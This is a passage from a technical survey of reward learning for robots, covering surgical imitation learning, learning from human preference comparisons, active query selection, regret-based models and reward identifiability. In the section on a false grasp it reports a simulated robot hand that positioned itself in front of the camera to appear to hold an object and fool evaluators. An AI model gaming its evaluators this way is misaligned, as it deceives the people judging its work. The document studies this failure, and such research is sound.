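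Pore, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations for Autonomous Soft-tissue Retraction*, used GAIL to train a robot to pull tissue aside and expose the area behind it. The policy completed the task with human-like movements and needed less practice than a reinforcement learning baseline without GAIL. It also worked on a real robot with a synthetic model of tissue.

The discriminator measures how closely an action resembles the expert's, not how good the result is. A gentler way of pulling the tissue would earn less than the expert's way if the discriminator could tell them apart. The reward is also hard to reuse, because if training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert. It then gives every action a probability of 50%, so every action earns the same reward of 0.69.

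Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration for Task Automation of Surgical Robot*, point out another drawback. When designers add a reward learned from demonstrations to a task reward, they still have to design the task reward carefully, and the policy can get stuck in mediocre behavior. Their alternative subtracts a penalty when the policy departs from the expert's estimated action. They trained the policy on 100 demonstrations per task, all generated by a script, because collecting many recordings from surgeons is often too expensive and raises ethical problems. These demonstrations show only what the programmer thought of, but the policy can go beyond them because it also learns from its own attempts and the task reward.

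### Why surgical demonstrations are difficult to learn from

Surgeons use different techniques for the same operation. One may advance the catheter early for support, while another sends the wire far ahead. A reward fitted to both may favor a mixture that neither would use. SWIRL also assumes that every demonstration succeeds and follows the same steps in the same order, so if one surgeon omits a precaution that the others take, the algorithm does not keep that precaution as a separate step. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) expect AI assistance to reduce differences between operators. That would require someone to decide which technique the system should follow.

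The recordings also leave out much of what the surgeon feels and intends. A wire resting lightly against an artery wall can have the same tip coordinates as one pressing hard. *Autonomous Soft Tissue Retraction Using Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a simulator can measure force precisely, but that doing so on physical models of tissue can be difficult. A surgeon might pause to be careful, because they are unsure or to wait for a new image, and each explanation suggests a different reward.

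In remote surgery, the surgeon also sees the robot's movements after a delay, as *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. At the simulator's top speed of 40 mm a second, a 0.2-second delay puts the wire 8 mm beyond where the surgeon sees it. An algorithm that pairs each action with the wire's true position at that moment would be using the wrong position, because the surgeon was responding to an earlier one.

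Maximum entropy methods allow for an expert's occasional mistakes, but they can't correct an error that every demonstrator makes, because they can't distinguish it from a preference. Other methods use attempts that people have ranked from worst to best, so they can learn from poor attempts too.

Serious complications are too rare to appear often in a small set of recordings. Thrombectomy perforates a vessel in about 1% of cases, tears its lining in 2% and sends pieces of clot further along the arteries in 9%, according to figures Robertshaw and colleagues cite. At a rate of 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 recordings contain no perforation, and about 300 would be needed for a 95% chance of including one. The 20 recordings from the 2024 study could not have contained a perforation, because the simulated walls were rigid. If one did appear in a set of recordings, an algorithm designed for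 competent demonstrators might treat the movements that caused it as desirable. Removing that recording would prevent this but would also remove the only example of a perforation to avoid.

Researchers could measure force in the laboratory and penalize it, as the 2025 study did in simulation. But according to the position statement, which drew on a panel of 22 specialists, they still need to find out how measurements in physical models relate to complications in living bodies. Until they do, a force penalty is based on an uncertain estimate of the harm.

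### Robots for stroke treatment in development

In August 2026, ARPA-H announced contracts worth up to $175.3 million over five years for seven teams working on autonomous surgery. Four teams are building robots that reach the brain through the arteries. Siemens Healthineers plans to combine reinforcement learning with physics-based navigation, and Philips plans to use imitation learning to control a steerable catheter. Of the other two, Magnendo will steer a guidewire with a magnet, and the University of California, San Diego, is developing a soft robot that extends itself through the vessels. Stanford is working on a tiny magnetic device that breaks up and removes clots, and a Berkeley team is building a crawling robot for other procedures.

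ARPA-H doesn't mention inverse reinforcement learning in its project descriptions. The teams must demonstrate autonomous abilities in a laboratory or biological model within 24 months, and complete autonomous operations in realistic models, animals or human cadavers within 60 months. Their funding depends on meeting such milestones.

The seventh team, led by the software company Kitware, will build a shared simulator for testing the four artery robots. Kitware (2026) describes it as an open-source platform that covers a range of anatomies and procedures. If the simulator includes vessels that tear and clots that break apart, developers could simulate complications too rare to appear in most sets of recordings, but they would still have to decide how heavily to penalize each one.

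## A simulated robot that learned a backflip from human comparisons

A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged hopping robot, but can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that serves as the reward function. They taught a simulated leg called Hopper to flip, land upright and flip again, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Others had already learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler problems. The approach later became a standard way to fine-tune language models.

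The team also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which took two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives it as

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,e + 0.05\,v)$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $e$ measures how hard the joints are driving the motion, and $v$ is the speed of backward travel. The leg flipped with this reward too, but the researchers found the result a lot less elegant. Their opinion isn't independent, since they had also given the feedback for the other version.

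### How the training loop works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy practices in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Another program fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

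The policy trained on the backflip for about 70 hours of simulated time. The reward model scored every step, so the person had to watch only a small part of the training.

The person has to keep making comparisons during training because the policy keeps reaching new situations. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behavior. In the video game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward model can only estimate the reward in situations nobody has judged. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out.

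### From choices to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the answers to a reward. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. If the returns are 2 and 1, the probability of preferring the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. As in the catheter study's formula, only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

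Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$L = -\sum \left[\,\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\,\right]$$

over all the pairs. Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The surprising answer also pushes the two returns about 2.7 times as hard as the expected one.

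People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. With this correction, a slip on a pair whose returns differ by 10 adds 3 to the loss instead of 10, so a few careless answers can't distort the reward much.

### Results against the true reward

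Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learning program. With 700 comparisons, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program answered using the true reward, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success.

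Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers were more efficient because the instructions told people to favor clips in which the robot stood upright. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Contractors gave the feedback on most of these tasks, following written rules. For Hopper, they had to choose the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, using its height to break ties. The eight tasks therefore show that comparisons can recover an objective that someone has already put into words. The backflip is closer to the real use of the method, but there was no true reward to score it against.

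Christiano and colleagues also found that, on the robot tasks, comparing clips worked much better than giving each one a numerical score, and that clips worked better than single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could understand quickly.

### A grasp that existed only on camera

OpenAI describes another experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators judged from the video and rewarded the pose.

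The Lego arm flipped its brick because of an error in the reward formula. Here the reward model may have predicted the evaluators' answers perfectly, but the answers themselves were wrong. Collecting more answers based on the same camera view would only have reinforced the error. The allowance for random answers doesn't help either, because people who see the same misleading picture make the same mistake every time.

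The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This solved the problem, but only after somebody had noticed it. A second camera or a touch sensor might also have exposed the false grasp. Surgical video has similar gaps, because when tissue hides a needle tip, a viewer can't see whether the tip is touching a vessel.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

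Adding the same number to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preferences, because two clips of equal length gain the same amount. Both rewards therefore fit the comparisons equally well, but they can have different best policies. Suppose a robot loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal, which ends the attempt. If we add 2 to every step, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays away from the goal, so its best policy is never to reach it.

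Christiano and colleagues made every attempt the same length so that the arbitrary zero point of the learned reward wouldn't make longer or shorter attempts score higher. The Hopper task usually ends an attempt when the robot falls over, and they replaced that rule with a penalty. An operation can't have a fixed length, so a surgical reward learned from comparisons would need another way to set the zero point.

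Comparisons also reveal little about how much risk is acceptable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning first, the safe action second and losing last, so the comparisons can't show which action is better.

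The same difficulty applies to the penalty for a puncture in the suturing case. Whether the penalty is 10 or 250, a careful judge would rather see the stitch left to the surgeon than a vessel punctured. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of a penalty only from how often people choose the worse clip. At a penalty of 10, it predicts that about one answer in 22,000 would favor the puncture, and at 250 practically none would. A few thousand such comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two penalties, even though the penalties lead to very different surgical policies.

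The model also assumes that only the summed reward affects a person's choice, and that people make fewer errors as the difference between clips grows. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, warns that the inferred reward can be poor if people are biased or irrational in ways the model doesn't include. The false grasp is an example of such a bias.

### Choosing which clips to compare

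A comparison between two clips provides at most one bit of information, and many provide much less because the answer is obvious in advance. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used a program to choose which trajectories a person compares. The program keeps a range of candidate reward weights and looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most candidates.

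Suppose 100 candidate sets of weights are equally plausible and the person never makes a mistake. If 50 of them predict that the person will choose the first trajectory, either answer eliminates 50. If 95 predict it, the answer eliminates 9.5 on average. Seven questions that split the candidates evenly would narrow 100 down to one. Because people make mistakes, the program lowers the probability it assigns to candidates that disagree with an answer instead of eliminating them.

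The program also constructs new trajectories for its questions that obey the physics of the car or robot, so it isn't limited to clips that a policy produced. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories. They also proved a limit on the number of questions needed and ran a study with real users.

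This rule often selects two nearly identical trajectories, as *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, points out. Every candidate then gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves every candidate's weight. The rule counts this as removing half the total weight, but the program learns nothing because the relative weights stay the same.

Later methods use the expected information gain,

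$$I = H[y] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H[y \mid w]\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the answer, $w$ is a set of reward weights and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the weights. For two identical clips both terms are 1, so the gain is 0. If the candidates split evenly and each is sure of its prediction, the gain is 1 bit. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes this as balancing what a correct answer would reveal against the person's ability to give one.

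*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which also combines comparisons with demonstrations, tested information gain against the older rule with simulated users. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning. Letting people answer "about equal" helped the older rule a lot, but learning was still faster with information gain.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

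### Judging by regret

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. One short clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

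Knox, who also led the study of driving rewards, and his colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far each step departs from the best available choice. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the return that the best policy would earn from a state onward. If the goal is 5 steps away, $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. Two steps in the right direction leave a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave a value of −7, and the regret is 4. Putting regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of return, with the sign reversed, gives a 98% chance of preferring the first clip.

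Knox and colleagues also compare a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall with a clip of a car that avoids a crash by scraping along the wall. If the first clip ends before the impact, it has the higher summed reward. The regret model ranks the second clip higher because its car ends up in a much safer position.

The change also removes some of the ambiguity described above. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best, even when tasks vary in length, whereas comparisons based on summed reward may not. In the gambling example, a person who judges by regret prefers the gamble whenever the odds justify it, even in a clip where it loses. But that person has to know the odds, and a surgeon who sees a shortcut succeed once may not know how often it causes a puncture.

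To test how people judge, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, including what every event was worth in dollars. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that they typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model described people's answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

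The regret model and the summed-reward model both always led to nearly optimal policies with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without them, it led to policies worse than random movement.

The regret model also has drawbacks, since it assumes that people can recognize the best choice and requires calculating the value of the best policy under every candidate reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with and so much research builds on it.

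The instructions people receive may affect which model fits. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which would push them toward judging by summed reward. For the video games, they also told the contractors to ignore how the program playing the game had got into its situation.

### Which step deserves the credit

A preference for one clip over another doesn't show which steps made the preferred clip better. The Bradley-Terry model compares only the clips' total scores, so it makes the same prediction whether the steps in a three-step clip score 1, 1 and 1 or 5, −1 and −1. Most methods still train the policy on the scores of individual steps, which are partly arbitrary.

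Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, use the total score at both stages. Following Knox and colleagues, they learn an advantage function $A$, which is regret with the sign reversed. They then train the policy to imitate recorded behavior, giving every step in a clip $\tau$ the same weight,

$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the sum of the advantages over the clip. With $\lambda = 1$, a clip with a total of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. A small $\lambda$ makes the policy copy only a few top clips, and a large one makes it copy good and bad clips almost equally. PAWS sets $\lambda$ automatically so that a chosen share of the data, 10% in the manipulation tests, effectively contributes to training.

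The table shows average success over ten simulated manipulation tasks, using the same type of network for both kinds of score.

| Comparisons | Copy all recorded behavior | Score each step | Score whole clips (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| 500 | 57% | 67% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, scoring each step was worse than ignoring the preferences. A program supplied these preferences, but Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people label 50 pairs each on two of the tasks. PAWS reached 86% at opening a door, compared with 77% for the best competing method. At pressing a button, the difference was two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

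PAWS gives every step in a clip the same weight, so it can't separate one dangerous movement from the skillful ones around it. Taranovic and colleagues, who tested it only in simulation, acknowledge that it works less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions. This is a serious limitation for surgery, where an injury may take a fraction of a second in an otherwise excellent attempt.

### Comparing on qualities that people name

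Sometimes neither clip is better overall. In one, a robot might move toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, while in the other it might use a spatula but drop the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name qualities in their own words, such as speed, hygiene and carefulness, and compare two attempts on each quality separately.

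The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the video and the name of a quality as input and outputs a score. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately. Because the qualities are named in ordinary language, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as related.

The policy is a pretrained vision-language-action model. During training, its written instruction includes the scores each recorded attempt received, so it learns what fast, slow, careful and careless attempts look like. When using the robot, the user asks for high scores. The researchers can then collect new attempts and comparisons and repeat the process.

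They tested the new method on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task for each method compared. The two middle columns below show results from using a single overall preference per video pair. One uses the same number of pairs as the new method, and the other uses extra pairs to bring the number of judgments closer to the new method's.

| Task | Imitation alone | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, extra pairs | Named qualities |
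|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 15% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 33% | 43% | 19% | 81% |

The average was 75% for named qualities and 37% for the next best method, which imitated the original demonstrations and later successful attempts. Part of this gap comes from the cube task, where the user chose the bowl by requesting a score and the other policies had no such input. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 40%. The extra pairs hardly improved the results for overall preferences, so more labels alone don't explain the advantage.

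The method could also combine qualities that never appeared together in a demonstration. In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed the robot placing a nut on the left peg either quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The policy learned to place it on the right peg in about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390.

For the toast task, people used 41 different labels, which the researchers reduced to five qualities for training the policy. According to their description of the data collection, the researchers set the qualities in advance for the other three real tasks, so the toast task is the clearest test of letting people choose their own.

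Torne and colleagues list three limitations: the method still needs human labels, someone has to choose which scores to request, and the policy can use only a fixed set of qualities. Choosing the scores means deciding how much speed to give up for less damage, so the user has to make that tradeoff instead of the designer. The user also can't request a score for a quality that nobody has named.

### What the feedback costs

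In 2017, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. For the video games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Real robot tasks take longer to judge because people watch two whole attempts. Torne and colleagues used between 239 and 325 pairs per task. Asking people to judge each pair on several qualities made each judgment about 1.85 times faster to collect, since they watched the videos only once. For folding shorts, collecting the same number of judgments with one overall preference per pair would have been too expensive, so the researchers stopped at 1,336 preferences. The robot also had to perform between 128 and 400 attempts per task for people to compare.

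A vision-language model can compare the clips instead of a person. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one to judge clips in six simulated tasks and reached an average success rate of about 88%, compared with 65% for an earlier system of this kind. They also trained a real robot on three tasks. The model often gave no answer when two clips looked alike, and with an earlier set of instructions it tended to favor whichever clip came second. Wu and colleagues had it describe each clip separately before comparing them, and trained a small network to predict which pairs it could judge. These measures reduce queries and errors, but a model that sees only one camera view can still mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp.

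## A kitchen robot whose demonstrations left out a hazard

A person who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may steer around the stove but ignore the cat. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method in which the robot guesses which hazards the demonstrations left out and asks the person about those. After ten questions, the robot kept the knife away from both the stove and the cat. With a standard way of choosing questions, it still passed closer to whichever one the demonstrations had left out.

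### The knife, the stove and the cat

The robot is a single arm with a knife in its gripper, and its reward is a weighted sum of six features. The three that matter are the horizontal distance to the stove, the horizontal distance to the cat, and how directly the blade points at the cat. The other three are distances to a mug, a Lego block and a Rubik's cube, included as distractions. The researchers chose the true weights themselves, so they could score what the robot learned.

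The method starts from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives a probability to every possible set of weights $w$ instead of picking one set:

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $P(w)$ is how plausible the weights were before the demonstrations. $P(D \mid w)$ is how likely a person with those weights would be to give these demonstrations. The program calculates this likelihood much as the maximum entropy method does.

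This calculation goes wrong if the person wasn't thinking about the cat. The program counts every path that happened to pass near the cat as evidence that the person doesn't mind, and it can become confident in a wrong weight. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified, meaning it matters to the person but the demonstrations give little reliable information about it.

### Guessing what is missing

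The program sorts the features into three groups. For each feature, it first gives a language model, GPT-5.2, a description of the task and prompts it ten times for a yes-or-no answer on whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored the feature. If most of the answers are "no", the program marks the feature as irrelevant. It then applies a variance-based test from the same researchers' earlier work to separate the remaining features into those the person controlled well and those that are underspecified.

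The program then updates its probability distribution over the weights, which it summarizes as a bell curve with a mean and a precision (the inverse of the variance).

| Group | Mean weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | From the demonstrations | From the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so every weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

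The precision for an irrelevant feature is the typical precision of the well-demonstrated features multiplied by the share of "no" answers. If the typical precision is 40 and nine out of ten answers about the mug are "no", the mug's weight has a precision of 36, which keeps it within about 0.17 of zero most of the time.

For each question, the program picks the pair of trajectories with the largest expected information gain and interprets the person's choice with the Bradley-Terry model. The edited probabilities leave only the underspecified features uncertain, so the most informative pairs differ in those features, and the program asks about the cat without needing a separate rule to do so.

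It can also tell the person what to look at, with a message such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

### Results after ten questions

Most of the published numbers come from two simulated tabletop scenes, in which a robot arm carries a utensil past a stove or carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. A program gave ten demonstrations that completely ignored one or two of the relevant features. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of missing features, the edited probabilities beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so a large part of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

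In the kitchen experiment, the researchers compared four methods when the cat, the stove or the direction of the blade was underspecified. They did all the learning in simulation, then ran the top trajectories on a real robot arm.

| Method | What sets it apart | Path when the cat or stove was underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Guesses the gaps and resets those weights | Clear of both |
| Oracle | Knows the true gaps | Clear of both |
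| Standard | Uses the demonstrations unedited | Closer to the neglected hazard |
| Random | Asks random questions | Closer to the neglected hazard |

When the direction of the blade was underspecified, all four methods produced similar paths. The knife's angle varied widely across the simulated trajectories, so even random questions often compared a blade pointing at the cat with one pointing away. Fewer trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove because the arm had little room to move. The standard and random methods therefore had fewer chances to learn how to balance the two distances, and they didn't restore the missing clearance after ten questions.

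The stove feature measures distance to the center of the cooktop, so the gripper can pass close to the stove's edge and still score as fairly far away. The gap between the methods here looked smaller on the real arm than their scores suggested. The Lego reward had a similar flaw in its reference point, and asking more questions about the weight would not fix it.

Twelve people tried the method on the coffee scene. Both the edited probabilities and the message about what to look at improved the learned reward, and the two worked best together. The message also cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had told the participants which four things mattered and given the program the true gaps, so the study didn't test whether the program could find a hazard nobody had mentioned.

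The message also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. People who judge only the distance to the laptop don't reveal how much of that distance they would give up to keep the cup further from a person.

### Two rewards that fit every demonstration

The kitchen is an example of a general problem called identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could determine the reward. Suppose the robot's reward is 10 for delivering the knife, minus 1 for each second it takes and minus $c$ for each second it spends within 30 cm of the cat. The cat was in another room during all the demonstrations, but later it sits beside the direct route.

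| Route | Time | Time near the cat | Return if $c = 0$ | Return if $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 s | 2 s | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 7 s | 0 s | 3 | 3 |

Both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, because $c$ never made a difference. But they lead to different routes when the cat is there, and more demonstrations without the cat wouldn't show which reward is right. If the person had taken the detour with the cat present, that would have suggested $c$ was above 1.5, but it could still have been 2 or 200.

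Cao and colleagues, whose work came up in the helicopter case, calculated how much freedom remains even when the policy $\pi$ is known perfectly. They assume a demonstrator who favors good actions but takes every action occasionally. For any choice of a number $v(s)$ for each state, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

leads to exactly the same policy. Here $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy fixes 300 of them and leaves 100 free. The underlying difficulty is that an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to, and the policy doesn't show which.

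They also proved that a second demonstrator can resolve this. The two must share a reward but have different discount factors, or work in environments where the same actions have different effects. If the two situations differ enough, by a precise criterion, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behavior in the endless tasks the theorem covers. A patient person and an impatient one respond differently to the same future reward, so comparing their behavior separates present rewards from future ones.

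The theorem requires perfect knowledge of both policies, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can magnify small errors in estimating them. The theorem also requires a demonstrator who sometimes takes each possible action in every state, including pointing a knife at a cat. The reward of a state that the demonstrator can't reach stays unknown, so if neither kitchen has a cat, demonstrations in the second add no information about rewards involving cats.

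### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

All of this assumes that the algorithm has the right model of how the person chooses actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in that model are harmless. If the algorithm assumes a perfect demonstrator, no error is harmless. If it uses the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, the inferred reward still leads to the right optimal policies as long as the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. A person who keeps forgetting the cat breaks this condition in the states where the cat matters.

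None of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the algorithm has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor may not give a nearly correct reward, contrary to what the two researchers had presumed in 2022. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies the same way) to 1 (the rankings are opposite). The worst-case difference is at least 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor.

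The potential-based bonuses from the block-stacking case show why. Take a reward that adds −90 for arriving beside the cat, 10 for every further step spent there and 100 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit is worth exactly zero however long it lasts. For example, staying forever gives

$$-90 + 0.9 \times \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 0$$

An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 therefore can't rule this addition out. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same visit is worth −90 + 0.95 × 200 = 100, so the addition makes staying beside the cat attractive. If the three numbers are larger, a smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect.

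Skalse and Abate also proved that two almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies, so a tiny error in observing the policy can lead us to mistake one reward for the other. These results describe worst cases. A reward limited to a few named features, like the kitchen's, can't express every such addition. This restriction may therefore avoid some of the problem, but the restricted set of rewards still has to contain the true one.

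Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an algorithm that also has to learn the person's irrationality. They describe behavior as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions. Any reward can then explain any behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. Someone who keeps the knife away from the cat may want the cat to be safe and plan well, or may want to hurt the cat and always choose the worst possible way to do it.

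Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second one, even though it sounds absurd. A program that describes the second person is hardly longer, because it needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and just happens to move that way. Unlike in the theorem about two demonstrators, observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

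People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. By this argument, an algorithm needs such assumptions too and can't get them from behavior alone. The kitchen method gets some of them from a language model, GPT-5.2. When a demonstrator passes close to the cat, their movement doesn't show whether they were careless or indifferent to the cat's safety. The method treats the movement as careless partly because the model classified cats as important.

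### Keeping several rewards and planning for the worst

If the data don't identify a single reward, the program can keep all the plausible ones and choose actions that are acceptable under each. In the two-route example, suppose the program starts with a 10% probability that $c$ is 5 and a 90% probability that it is 0. Demonstrations without the cat leave these probabilities unchanged. The average return of the direct route is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5, compared with 3 for the detour, so a robot that maximizes the average still carries the knife past the cat. The worst possible return is −4 for the direct route and 3 for the detour, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

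Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to rewards that people write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. The probability that a designer with true weights $w$ writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

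where $\tilde{\phi}$ contains the average feature totals that the robot produces in the training environment when it follows $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A designer is thus likely to write a reward that leads to good behavior in training. If the training environment had no cat, the written weight for cats had no effect on that behavior, and the program treats it as unknown.

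The robot then samples a set of plausible weights $w_i$ and chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

A stricter version uses the worst weights for each step separately. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights.

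Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove into the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it when its sensors identified each type of terrain, and still did well when it had only raw measurements and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier trained on the three familiar types labeled the terrain first, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A surgical robot that has to assign every tissue to a familiar category could make a similar error.

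### One reward for each environment

A designer usually adjusts one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The program treats each as independent evidence about the same true weights and multiplies the probabilities:

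$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w)$$

An environment with a vase and no person helps to determine the weight for vases, and another helps with the weight for people.

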